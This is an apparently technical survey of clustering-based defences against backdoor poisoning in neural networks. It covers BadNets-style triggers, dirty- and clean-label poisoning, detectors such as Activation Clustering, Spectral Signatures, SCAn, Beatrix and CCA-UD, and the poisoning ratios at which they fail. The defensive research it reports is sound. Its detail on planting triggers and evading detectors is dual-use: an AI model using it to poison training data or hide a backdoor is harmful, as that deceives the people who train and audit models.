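# Clustering-based backdoor detection in vision transformers, generative models and recurrent networks

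## Backdoors and the idea of clustering learned features

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model during training. The model performs normally on ordinary inputs and misbehaves only when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. Researchers published the first such attacks on neural networks in 2017, and the first defences followed in 2018. One family of defences searches the training data for the attacker's examples. The defender records the internal values that the trained model computes for each example, groups the examples by the similarity of those values (clustering), and tests whether one of the groups came from the attacker. Researchers developed these methods on convolutional networks that classify images. Other kinds of network compute different internal values, so the same grouping may not appear in them.

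### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built what has become the standard example of a backdoor, using 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs divided into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied stop signs from the training set, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and added them to the training data. They did not alter the network itself. After training, it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, so a buyer who checked that figure would have found little wrong. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a gain on warning signs partly offset the loss. They then photographed a stop sign near their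 office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The yellow square is the trigger, "speed limit" is the target class, and the altered stop signs are the poisoned samples. Triggers can be less conspicuous. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes an attack on face recognition that blends black-framed glasses into the photograph. Each affected pixel becomes λv + (1 − λ)x, where x is the original pixel, v is the trigger pixel, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how visible the glasses are. Poisoning about one training image in ten thousand gave a success rate above 90%. Another attack in the overview slightly warps the whole image instead of adding a pattern.

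The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack, also called a corrupted-label attack. The attacker takes images from other classes, inserts the trigger and assigns the target label, so anyone inspecting the speed-limit images would find stop signs among them. In a clean-label attack, the attacker keeps the original labels and puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so every image matches its label. This is stealthier but harder to carry out, presumably because the model can classify these images by their real content and relies less on the trigger. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, tried a clean-label attack on handwritten digits, targeting each of the ten digits in turn. The attack succeeded for three digits when 6.9% of the target-class images carried the trigger,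 and for only five when 45% did.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the backdoor takes effect. For a classifier, researchers compute it over images from outside the target class, since images from the target class should receive that label anyway. In the digit experiments, the authors counted an attack as successful only if this rate exceeded 90% and accuracy on clean images stayed within one percentage point of a backdoor-free model's.

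A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. The two rates need to be read together, because a detector that flagged every sample would score 100% on both.

Papers use "poisoning ratio" for two different measures of how much data the attacker has poisoned. One is the share of poisoned samples in the whole training set. The other, the class poisoning ratio, is their share among all samples with the target label. In their overview, Guo and colleagues write α for the first and β for the second, but in their 2023 paper they write α for the class poisoning ratio.

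The poisoned share of a class can be much larger than the poisoned share of the whole dataset. The traffic-sign set in the 2023 paper has 16 classes of 1,200 images each. If an attacker adds 300 poisoned images to one class, they make up 20% of the 1,500 images with that label, but only about 1.5% of the 19,500 images overall. In general, for C classes of equal size before the attack and a class poisoning ratio β, the share of the whole dataset is β / (C(1 − β) + β). With a thousand classes, the same 20% becomes 0.025%. Clean-label attacks can poison only the images in the target class, which limits their share of the dataset. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, that poisoning an entire class of CIFAR-100 (a standard set of small images in 100 classes) affects only 1% of the dataset.

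Clustering detectors usually examine one label at a time, so the class poisoning ratio determines the size of the poisoned group relative to the clean one. The poisoned share of the whole dataset affects how many clean images are wrongly flagged for each poisoned image present. In the traffic-sign example, a false positive rate of 5% across all classes would mean flagging 960 clean images, more than three times the number of poisoned images.

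### Same label, different reasons

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the previous layer's numbers by learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. An input's feature vector is the list of its activations at one chosen layer, usually the last before the output. The classifier is then F(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), where f₁ turns the image x into a feature vector and f₂ turns that vector into a class. In the 2023 experiments, the vector had 128 entries for the digit network and 9,216 for a network that classified clothing.

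In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argued that a backdoored network gives poisoned and clean images the same label for different reasons. It labels a clean image as a speed-limit sign because it detects the features of speed-limit signs. It gives a stop sign with a sticker that same label because it detects the features of a stop sign together with the trigger. If activations record how the network arrived at its output, the two kinds of image should have different feature vectors.

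They checked this on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, using a nonsense signature at the end of the text as the trigger in the reviews. For each poisoned class, they plotted the activations of the last hidden layer along the three directions of greatest variation. Poisoned and clean samples formed two distinct groups. The positive reviews, which the attack had not targeted, did not split this way. These results fit an earlier observation by Gu and colleagues that three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign networks were active if and only if the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons.

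This assumption, that poisoned and clean samples with the same label lie apart in feature space, later became known as latent separability. It is plausible, but training does not guarantee it. Training rewards the network only for the right final label, and f₂ can map both kinds of vector to the target class whether they lie far apart or close together. The gap is likely to be smaller in a clean-label attack, because the poisoned images share the genuine features of the target class and differ from their neighbours only by the trigger.

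A gap between clusters does not prove poisoning either. A clean class may contain several kinds of image, and Guo and colleagues note that clean classes split into several clusters. A detector therefore has to find the clusters and then decide which of them, if any, is poisoned. This second step, the poisoned-cluster test, requires further assumptions.

### Three tasks and the access each requires

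Backdoor detection covers three tasks, which the overview by Guo and colleagues separates by what the defender examines. Clustering in the sense above applies to only one of them.

| Task | What the defender examines | Access required | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-set inspection | Every labelled training sample | The training data; for clustering, also the activations of a model trained on them | Which samples to remove before retraining |
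| Model inspection | The finished model | Weights and activations, or only the right to query the model; often some clean data | Whether the model contains a backdoor |
| Input screening | Each input as it arrives in use | The input and the model's output; for some methods also activations | Whether to reject this input |

A defender can inspect the training set only if they control the training or at least hold the data used in it. In that case, the attacker has slipped samples into a dataset that someone else uses, for instance by posting them on the web for a scraper to find. If the attacker is the trainer, the defender never sees the poisoned images. In the first scenario in *BadNets*, a customer hands over a dataset, and the trainer poisons it and returns only the finished weights. Clustering the customer's own copy of the data would reveal nothing, because that copy is clean.

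The defender first trains a model on the suspect data, including any poisoned samples, then extracts the feature vectors, clusters them, removes the samples that look poisoned and trains again. Training has to come first because the features reveal a backdoor only if the model has learned it. Besides the data and the model, the 2023 method needs a small set of known clean samples from every class, while the method of Chen and colleagues needs no trusted data.

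A company that downloads a finished model has the weights but usually not the training set, so it has to inspect the model itself. Someone who reaches a model only through a paid interface has neither, and can use only black-box defences, which *STEP* (2026), a paper on audio backdoors, defines as those that work on model outputs alone. Input screening can use feature vectors if the defender can read them, but a single incoming image cannot be clustered on its own, so the defender has to compare it with data gathered beforehand.

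These restrictions matter in practice. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed start from an already trained model. Users are less likely to hold the training data when the model and its training set are larger. For large image generators and language models, the lack of data can rule out clustering regardless of what features the model has learned.

### Four kinds of network, four kinds of feature

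A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each neuron depends only on a small region of the layer below, and all neurons in one channel share the same filter. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. The activations of a convolutional layer form a grid, with several numbers at each position. Near the output, the network averages or flattens this grid into one vector for the whole image, and the clustering detectors use that vector. A small sticker in one corner can affect that vector only through many local steps.

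*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which does not use convolution. The model cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches of side P, giving N = HW/P² patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 yields 196. Each patch becomes a token, represented by a vector. In every layer, attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, so any patch can influence any other within a single layer. Many models add an extra token, [CLS], that does not represent a patch. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) explains that the final classification step uses only this token's vector from the last layer. With the [CLS] token, the example image gives a defender 197 vectors per layer to choose from, and the [CLS] vector is the obvious candidate.

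A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little at a time. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) showed that this can produce high-quality images. Training adds random noise to an image, in an amount set by a noise level called the timestep, and teaches the network to predict that noise. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) gives the usual form, in which a function ε_θ(x_t, t) takes the noisy image x_t and the timestep t, and training reduces the distance between its output and the added noise ε. The same image has different activations at different timesteps and with different random noise, so it has no single feature vector. The model also outputs an image rather than one of a fixed list of classes, so a detector that begins by collecting all samples with the same label has no obvious way to group them.

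A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the readings of a sensor, one element at a time. It keeps a vector called the hidden state and computes each new state from the previous one and the current element. In the simplest version, h_t = φ(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b), where W, U and b are learned and stay the same at every step. A sequence of a hundred words produces a hundred hidden states, and a trigger word in the middle can affect only those from its own position onwards. Many classifiers use the last state, which reflects the trigger only if its effect lasts through all the steps in between.

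### The question of 2023

In 2023, Guo and colleagues proposed CCA-UD as a universal defence against backdoors. They tested it with dirty and clean labels, with triggers that were local patches, image-wide patterns or warps, and with poisoned samples making up between a few per cent and more than half of the target class. All five networks in these tests were convolutional image classifiers, ranging from a four-layer digit classifier to an Inception-ResNet for faces. Two years later, Abad and colleagues found that researchers had still developed most defences on convolutional networks and left vision transformers "largely unexplored".

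The CCA-UD paper leaves for future work whether the method works outside image classification, and whether it works against backdoors in "modern architectures (e.g. vision transformers)", in generative models and in sequential models, "recurrent neural networks in particular". It cites a study on how to backdoor diffusion models for the generative case, and a recurrent network that summarises documents for the sequential case.

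## How clustering detectors work on convolutional classifiers

CCA-UD is the latest in a line of detectors that goes back to Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering (Chen et al.), both from 2018. SCAn followed in 2019 and Beatrix in 2022. All five use the features of a trained classifier and examine the training set one label at a time. Activation Clustering, SCAn and CCA-UD divide each class into groups and decide whether one of the groups is poisoned. Spectral Signatures and Beatrix instead score each sample.

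### From training images to points in space

Each method takes its feature vectors from one layer of the trained network, chosen partly by experiment. Chen and colleagues use the last hidden layer because, on handwritten digits, they detected more poison with it alone than when they included earlier layers. They suggest that early layers respond to low-level features and only add noise. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, succeeded with many of the later layers of a residual network (a deep convolutional network whose blocks each add a correction to their input). They chose the second-to-last block because it let them remove the most poisoned images on average. Guo and colleagues found that CCA-UD performed about equally well at every layer.

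The defender then sorts the vectors by label. Without this step, clustering would mostly recover the classes, since a classifier learns to separate them. The pseudocode for Activation Clustering sorts by the label that the network predicts, and Beatrix compares a sample with its predicted class. Spectral Signatures and CCA-UD use the label in the dataset. The two labels are the same for a poisoned sample that the network has learned.

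Feature vectors can have thousands of entries. In that many dimensions, near and far points lie at similar distances, so clustering by distance works badly. The clustering methods therefore usually compress the vectors first. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the few directions along which the data vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the values are statistically independent of one another. UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), a non-linear method, arranges the points in a few dimensions so that close neighbours stay close.

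What remains is to group the points and to run the poisoned-cluster test. The methods differ most in these two steps.

### Two clusters in every class

Activation Clustering uses ICA to reduce each vector to ten numbers. In tests, ICA worked better than PCA, and six or fourteen numbers gave similar results. The method then runs k-means with k = 2, which places two centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Chen and colleagues also tried other clustering algorithms, including DBSCAN, which CCA-UD later adopted, and found k-means the best in speed and accuracy.

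With k = 2, the algorithm splits every class into two clusters, whether or not the class contains poison. Three proposed methods aim to distinguish poisoned classes from clean ones.

The method that takes the least computation is to compare the sizes of the clusters. In the experiments, clean classes split fairly evenly, at most 70 to 30. In a poisoned class, one cluster held almost exactly the poisoned samples, so a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. The defender has to decide beforehand the largest share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned, and treats any cluster below that share as suspect.

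The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. A point's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The class's score is the average over all its points. It approaches 1 for tight, distant clusters and 0 for overlapping ones. Clean classes scored at most 0.11, and most poisoned ones scored 0.15 or more. The paper suggests a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but no threshold would have sorted every case correctly, because a class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

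The third test, exclusionary reclassification, was the most reliable. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new network without it, and uses that network to classify the removed samples. The number of samples assigned their training label is l, and the number assigned the most common other label is p. Clean samples should mostly be assigned their training label. Dirty-label poison should be assigned to its original class, because the new network has never seen the trigger. The defender treats a cluster as poisoned if l/p is below 1. Across ten classes, the ratio never exceeded 0.13 for poisoned clusters and never fell below 3.5 for clean ones. Each removal requires an extra round of training. The test also depends on the poisoned samples being mislabeled. In a clean-label attack, the removed images belong to the target class, so the new network would presumably assign them their training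 label and the test would pass the cluster as clean.

In the original experiments, with 10% of each digit class poisoned, the clusters matched the true division into poisoned and clean samples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering raw pixels instead reached only 58.6%, which suggests that the separation comes from what the network has learned. On traffic signs, the clusters matched the true division exactly with 15% and with 33% of the class poisoned. Poisoning 10% did not produce a working backdoor, so detection could not be tested at that level. In another experiment, the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class, which was poisoned with images of 4, 5 and 6. Clustering separated poisoned from clean data with 99.9% accuracy, even though it could have divided the class by digit. The paper's explanation is that the network had to learn to tell 4, 5 and 6 from the merged class but had no reason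 to learn the differences within that class.

In the film-review experiment, the poisoned samples were positive reviews with the signature "travelerthehorse" and a negative label. Clustering split the reviews labelled negative into groups of 4,798 and 479, which exactly matched the true division between clean and poisoned samples. When the main topics of each cluster were extracted, the signature appeared in both topics of the smaller one, along with "good" and "fun". Text classifiers of that period were often recurrent, but this one was Denny Britz's implementation of the network from Yoon Kim's 2014 paper *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*. It slides filters over neighbouring words much as an image network slides them over neighbouring pixels, so the experiment does not show that the method extends beyond convolutional networks.

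### One direction, one score per sample

Spectral Signatures does without clusters. Let R(x₁), …, R(xₙ) be the feature vectors of all samples with one label, and R̂ their mean. The defender subtracts R̂ from each vector and finds the direction v along which the centred vectors vary most. In the language of linear algebra, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred vectors. Each sample then receives the outlier score

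τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)².

The defender supplies an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples, removes 1.5 times that many samples, starting with the highest-scoring, and trains a new network from scratch.

The method works if v points from the clean samples towards the poisoned ones. Suppose that a share ε of the class is poisoned, and let Δ be the difference between the clean and the poisoned mean. The covariance matrix of the whole class, which describes its spread in every direction, is then

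(1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms are the spread within each group. The third is extra spread along the line between the two means. If Δ is large enough, the third term dominates and v points nearly along that line. The overall mean lies much nearer to the mean of the larger, clean group, so the poisoned samples have higher scores. With ε = 0.1, the poisoned mean is nine times as far from the overall mean as the clean mean is.

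Tran and colleagues prove that if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction and ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, then some cut-off along v misplaces less than a share ε of each group. The guarantee requires a larger gap between the means as the poisoned group shrinks, from about 7.7σ for a class with 10% poison to about 24.5σ for one with 1%. Tran and colleagues call the constant 6 somewhat arbitrary, and the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may succeed with smaller gaps.

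The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 250 or 500 mislabelled images added to a class of 5,000. The triggers were a single pixel or a small X or L. In most runs the method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst run reported for this network, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the attack success rate after retraining still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. A network trained on clean data misclassified 1.2% of the same images. As the theory predicts, adding aeroplanes labelled as birds raised the largest singular value of the bird class from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second largest only from 1,116 to 1,207. A second convolutional network, of the VGG type, gave similar results. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poison.

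The algorithm does not determine whether a class is poisoned, so it removes samples from every class. With a bound of 500, it discards 750 images from each of the ten classes, losing at least 7,000 clean images to catch 500 poisoned ones. Guo and colleagues object that a defender rarely knows such a bound. However, the method is simple and remains in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it, still label by label, to models of program code.

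### Using the other classes as a yardstick

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures examine each class separately. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued that a single class provides too little information when poisoned and clean vectors overlap, as they do when the trigger works only on images from one particular class. Their method, SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer), estimates the normal spread of vectors from all the classes together.

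SCAn treats a feature vector as a sum, r = μₜ + e. The identity μₜ is the same for all samples of class t, and the variation e covers everything else, such as lighting, pose or facial expression. SCAn assumes that e follows the same distribution in every class. A smile, for example, changes pictures of different people in much the same way. This lets the defender estimate the covariance matrix S of the variation from a small clean dataset and use it for every class, including one that may be poisoned.

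For each class, SCAn begins by dividing the samples into two groups at random. It estimates their means μ₁ and μ₂ and computes the direction S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), along which the groups are easiest to separate given the normal variation. It reassigns each sample according to the side of the midpoint on which it falls, and repeats until the groups are stable. It then compares two hypotheses: that the class has one centre μₜ, or that it has two. The test statistic is

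Jₜ = Σ [(r − μₜ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μₜ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μⱼ)],

where the sum runs over all samples in the class and μⱼ is the mean of the group to which the sample belongs. Jₜ is large if two centres fit the samples much better than one. The factor S⁻¹ measures every distance against the normal variation in that direction. A shift of 2 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5 contributes 16, and the same shift along a direction with a standard deviation of 4 contributes 0.25. A small displacement can therefore reveal the poison if clean images hardly ever move that way.

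Two centres always fit at least slightly better than one, so the defender needs a threshold for Jₜ. SCAn standardises Jₜ and measures how far it is from the median across all classes, in units of the typical distance from that median. A class counts as contaminated if the result exceeds e² ≈ 7.39. This comparison assumes that most classes are clean.

Tang and colleagues used convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 for general objects and ResNet-101 for faces. Against ordinary attacks, in which the trigger works on images from any class, SCAn and Activation Clustering both identified 95% of the poisoned classes in traffic signs and CIFAR-10 without flagging any clean classes. The main experiments used clean data equal to 10% of the dataset, but 0.3% was enough in a further test.

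### Correlations between channels

In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) addressed attacks in which every image carries a different trigger. They found that such attacks can leave the poisoned and clean vectors with similar means, which makes them hard to separate with methods that look for two centres. They also tested SCAn's assumption that features follow a normal distribution, and about 60% of the features failed the test.

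The Beatrix detector examines how the channels of a convolutional layer vary together. Let v be the activations of one image, arranged as a table with one row per channel and one column per position in the image. For each pair of channels, the Gram matrix G = vvᵀ contains the sum over all positions of the product of their activations. Suppose that two channels are active only at the first of three positions, so both have activations (1, 0, 0). Their entry is 1. If the second channel is active at the third position instead, (0, 0, 1), the entry is 0, although the average of each channel is unchanged. Beatrix also computes higher-order matrices, G^p, by raising the activations to the power p before multiplying and taking the p-th root afterwards, which gives more weight to the strongest activations. Four orders proved sufficient.

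The matrix is symmetric, so Beatrix keeps only half of it. It joins the halves from all orders into one list, which has 525,312 entries for a layer with 512 channels and four orders. From a few clean images of each class, it computes the median of every entry and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from that median. When Beatrix scores a new sample, an entry within ten MADs of its median contributes nothing, and an entry outside that range contributes its relative excess. The sample's score is the average contribution. The defender sets the threshold from clean images, for example so that 95% of them score below it.

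Beatrix is an anomaly detector that can test one image at a time, so it can also screen inputs. To decide whether a whole class is infected, it splits the class's samples into two groups by their scores and measures how much the groups' distributions differ, without assuming that either group is normally distributed. It then compares this difference across classes, using the same threshold as SCAn, e².

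Beatrix used 30 clean images per class, though eight were enough in one test. On conventional attacks with a fixed trigger, it identified infected classes only slightly better than its predecessors, as measured by F1 score, which combines the share of infected classes found with the share of alarms that were correct. On traffic signs, Beatrix scored 96.8%, SCAn 96.2% and Activation Clustering 92.5%. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix scored 92.7%, SCAn 91.4% and Activation Clustering 79.1%. The image classifiers in the main experiments were again convolutional (ResNet and VGG models).

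### Density instead of a fixed number of clusters

CCA-UD clusters the samples of each class and determines the number of clusters from the data. It uses UMAP to reduce each sample's vector to two dimensions, then applies DBSCAN (Density-Based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise) to the resulting points.

DBSCAN finds clusters, which are dense regions of any shape surrounded by sparser space. It has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points, minPts. A point is a core point if at least minPts points, counting itself, lie within the radius. Every point within the radius of a core point joins its cluster. If one of these is also a core point, its neighbours join too, and the cluster grows until there are no more core points to add. Cluster members that are not core points are border points. A point that is not within the radius of any core point is an outlier.

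DBSCAN avoids a weakness of k-means, which groups points by their distance to a cluster centre and may therefore split a large clean group instead of isolating a small poisoned one. DBSCAN can keep 1,200 clean points together and 60 poisoned points apart if the gap between the two groups is wider than its neighbourhood radius. It can also find five clusters in a class with five kinds of image.

Guo and colleagues set minPts to 20 and the radius to 0.8 in all their experiments. The radius is meaningful only on the scale of the UMAP plane. With minPts at 20, an isolated group of fewer than 20 poisoned samples cannot form a cluster, but CCA-UD would still catch them because it counts every outlier as poisoned without further examination. If the same samples lay next to a clean cluster, the cluster would absorb them.

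### Adding a cluster's deviation to clean samples

The more original part of CCA-UD is its test for whether a cluster is poisoned. The defender checks whether the difference between the cluster and ordinary members of its class can make the classifier assign other images to that class. The test ignores the cluster's size and shape, and it returns to the full feature vectors.

Take cluster k of class i. Its centroid r̄ is the average feature vector f₁(x) of its samples. The deviation vector is the difference between this centroid and the average of known clean samples of the same class:

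β = r̄ − mean of f₁(x) over the clean samples of class i.

The defender adds β to the feature vector of every clean sample from the other classes and lets the final part of the network, f₂, classify the result. The misclassification ratio is the share of these samples that now land in class i:

MR = share of clean samples x outside class i with f₂(ReLU(f₁(x) + β)) = i.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer that produces the network's feature vectors ends in ReLU, so those vectors contain no negative entries. Applying ReLU to the altered vector makes it non-negative too, like the vectors f₂ normally receives. The cluster counts as poisoned if MR ≥ 1 − θ, where θ is a threshold between 0 and 1.

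A small example with invented numbers, modelled on an illustration by Guo and colleagues, shows the calculation. Let the feature vectors have three entries, (x, y, z), and let the attacker target class 3 with a clean-label attack. The third entry responds only to the trigger. The network's score for class 1 is y, and its score for class 3 is x + z. The known clean samples of class 3 have the average (4, 1, 0), and the suspect cluster has the centroid (4, 1, 5). The deviation is

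β = (4, 1, 5) − (4, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 5).

A clean sample of class 1 has the features (1, 4, 0). The network gives it a score of 4 for class 1 and 1 for class 3, so it correctly chooses class 1. Adding β changes the features to (1, 4, 5). The score for class 1 is still 4, but the score for class 3 is now 1 + 5 = 6, so the network chooses class 3. If the same happens to most other samples, MR is close to 1.

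Suppose that class 3 also contains a harmless cluster, perhaps of images taken in poor light, with the centroid (4.3, 0.8, 0). Its deviation is (0.3, −0.2, 0), which changes the class-1 sample to (1.3, 3.8, 0). The scores are 3.8 and 1.3, so the label stays the same. A clean class can therefore split into several clusters without the detector flagging it.

In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned cluster consists of images from other classes, so its deviation contains their features as well as the trigger's. If the cluster in the example came entirely from class 1 and had the centroid (1, 4, 5), the deviation would be (−3, 3, 5). Adding it to (1, 4, 0) gives (−2, 7, 5), which ReLU turns into (0, 7, 5). Class 1 then scores 7 and class 3 scores 5, so the label does not flip, because the deviation has strengthened the features of class 1 along with the trigger. If the trigger component were 8,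 class 3 would score higher, by 8 to 7. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the extra features but expect the trigger to outweigh them, since the network has learned to associate it with the target class. In their usual dirty-label attacks, the poisoned images come from all the other classes, which dilutes the features of any single class.

The defender chooses θ so that about 5% of the known clean samples are flagged by mistake. The reported values are 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.95 for faces. By the definition above, a cluster therefore counts as poisoned if its deviation flips at least 2% of the clean samples for CIFAR-10, or 5% for faces. Cutoffs this low can work only if the deviations of clean clusters flip almost no clean samples.

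### Results on five convolutional networks

Guo and colleagues tested CCA-UD on five tasks, each with a different network, and reran the earlier methods on the same data. They measure performance by the area under the curve (AUC) of true positive rate against false positive rate as the threshold varies. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For digits, traffic signs and clothes, the table shows averages over many target classes and class poisoning ratios up to 55%. "Ramp" is a brightness gradient across the whole image, and "wave" is a faint pattern of stripes.

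| Task and trigger | Attack | Network | Activation Clustering | SCAn | Beatrix | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), 3×3 patch | Dirty label | Four-layer network | 0.728 | 0.848 | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| Digits, ramp | Dirty label | Four-layer network | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0.908 | 0.996 |
| Digits, 3×3 patch | Clean label | Four-layer network | 0.785 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.981 |
| Traffic signs, wave | Dirty label | ResNet18 | 0.897 | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
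| Clothes, ramp | Clean label | AlexNet | 0.900 | not run | 0.519 | 0.997 |

CCA-UD leads in four of the five rows. Beatrix and SCAn are slightly ahead in the fifth, the clean-label attack on digits. The authors did not run SCAn on the clothes task because it needed more than seven days to process the 9,216-entry vectors from that task's network. They attribute Beatrix's near-random result on the same task to the vectors' length.

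At the chosen threshold, CCA-UD flagged 96.5% to 100% of the poisoned samples in these five settings and 5.0% to 5.8% of the clean samples in the target class. These averages include only attacks that successfully implanted a backdoor, so each clean-label average covers just a few target classes.

The CIFAR-10 tests of CCA-UD used the convolutional network VGG19 and three dirty-label attacks: a patch that works on every class, a patch that works on only one source class, and a warp of the whole image. The paper plots AUC at five class poisoning ratios from 9.6% to 45% but gives no average. CCA-UD's AUC stays at about 1 for the patch that works on every class and for the warp. At the chosen threshold, CCA-UD flagged 99.6% of the poisoned samples and 0.2% of the clean ones in the target class, averaged over the three attacks.

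The face experiment used an Inception-ResNet-v1 network and the twelve people with the most images in a collection of YouTube frames. Images of one face vary more than those of one digit, and the clean classes did split into several clusters. With a 30-by-30-pixel patch as the trigger, the authors describe the AUC as almost perfect at every ratio but again give no average. With three different patches aimed at three people, the AUC averaged about 0.99, compared with 0.999 for Beatrix and 0.833 for SCAn.

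In 2018, Chen and colleagues got near-perfect results with Activation Clustering when they poisoned between 10% and 33% of a class. The newer averages on digits are weak, but they include poisoning ratios below and above that range, where the method does much worse. A high AUC does not guarantee that a defender can find the right threshold. Guo and colleagues found no single threshold for Activation Clustering that worked at every ratio. For SCAn, Beatrix and CCA-UD, however, a threshold set on clean data kept the false positive rate close to the intended level on poisoned data.

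### Five assumptions

These methods depend on the following conditions. A convolutional image classifier meets most of them by default, but for other kinds of model, each one has to be checked.

1. **Labels define the groups.** All five methods collect the samples with one label and look for outsiders among them. SCAn and the class-level test of Beatrix also compare the labels with one another, so they need several labels, most of them clean.

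2. **Each sample has one vector.** The network must turn every input into a list of numbers of the same length, with each number in the same role every time. A convolutional classifier does this when it averages or flattens its last grid of activations. Beatrix uses the grid itself, but still reduces each image to one list of channel products.

3. **Poisoned and clean vectors separate.** This is latent separability, and each method requires its own version of it. Activation Clustering needs two compact groups, and Spectral Signatures needs distant means. SCAn can work with a smaller gap if the normal variation is the same in every class. Beatrix needs a difference in how channels vary together, and CCA-UD needs a gap that survives the reduction to two dimensions.

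4. **The poisoned group has a detectable size or density.** Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures treat the smaller or more remote group as the poisoned one, which is wrong once poison makes up more than half of the class. The gap that guarantees success for Spectral Signatures grows as the group shrinks. In CCA-UD, 20 neighbouring points make a cluster. Beatrix depends least on this condition when it scores single samples, because it compares each one with clean data.

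5. **A classifier head exists on which to test a cluster.** CCA-UD needs a function f₂ that accepts an altered feature vector and returns a class, as well as clean samples of other classes to alter. Exclusionary reclassification needs a new classifier and a wrong label for the poison to reveal. Cluster size, silhouette scores and spectral scores require no head. They can show that a group is unusual, but not that its features change the model's output.

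## Where clustering already fails on convolutional classifiers

A clustering detector that misses poisoned samples in a vision transformer might have missed the same samples in a convolutional network. A failure on another architecture therefore counts as a failure of transfer only if the same detector succeeds on a convolutional classifier against a similar, equally effective attack with a similar class poisoning ratio. On convolutional networks, detectors fail mainly when the poisoned samples make up too small or too large a share of their class, or when their feature vectors overlap with those of clean samples.

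### From the share of the dataset to the share of the class

Papers usually report p, the poisoned share of the whole dataset. Let q be the target class's share of the dataset before the attack. If the attacker relabels images from other classes, the target class grows from q to q + p, and the class poisoning ratio is

p / (q + p).

With ten equal classes, q is 10%. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, poisoned samples make up 0.01/0.11, or 9.1%, of the target class. If 0.1% is poisoned, they make up about 1%. With more classes, q is smaller, so the same p produces a much larger poisoned share of the target class.

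| Poisoned share of dataset | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |

In a clean-label attack the class does not grow, so the ratio is p/q.

Abad and colleagues found that 1% and 5% are the most common poisoning rates in papers on defences. At 5%, poisoned samples make up a third of the target class on CIFAR-10 and a large majority on CIFAR-100, so results at the same rate are not directly comparable across the two datasets. Very small rates also matter, because some attacks on language models need only a near-constant number of poisoned documents, regardless of the size of the training set.

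### Too few and too many

Guo and colleagues ran all their detectors at fixed class poisoning ratios. The table shows the share of poisoned samples that each detector flagged in the digit experiment with mislabelled images and a 3×3 patch, averaged over ten target classes. It also gives the AUC of Activation Clustering.

| Class poisoning ratio | Activation Clustering | AUC of Activation Clustering | SCAn | Beatrix | CCA-UD |
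|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0% | 0.563 | 20.7% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| 5.0% | 9.9% | 0.628 | 69.6% | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| 9.6% | 39.5% | 0.757 | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 13.4% | 79.2% | 0.958 | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 18.6% | 99.4% | 0.997 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 25.8% | 99.3% | 0.997 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 100% |
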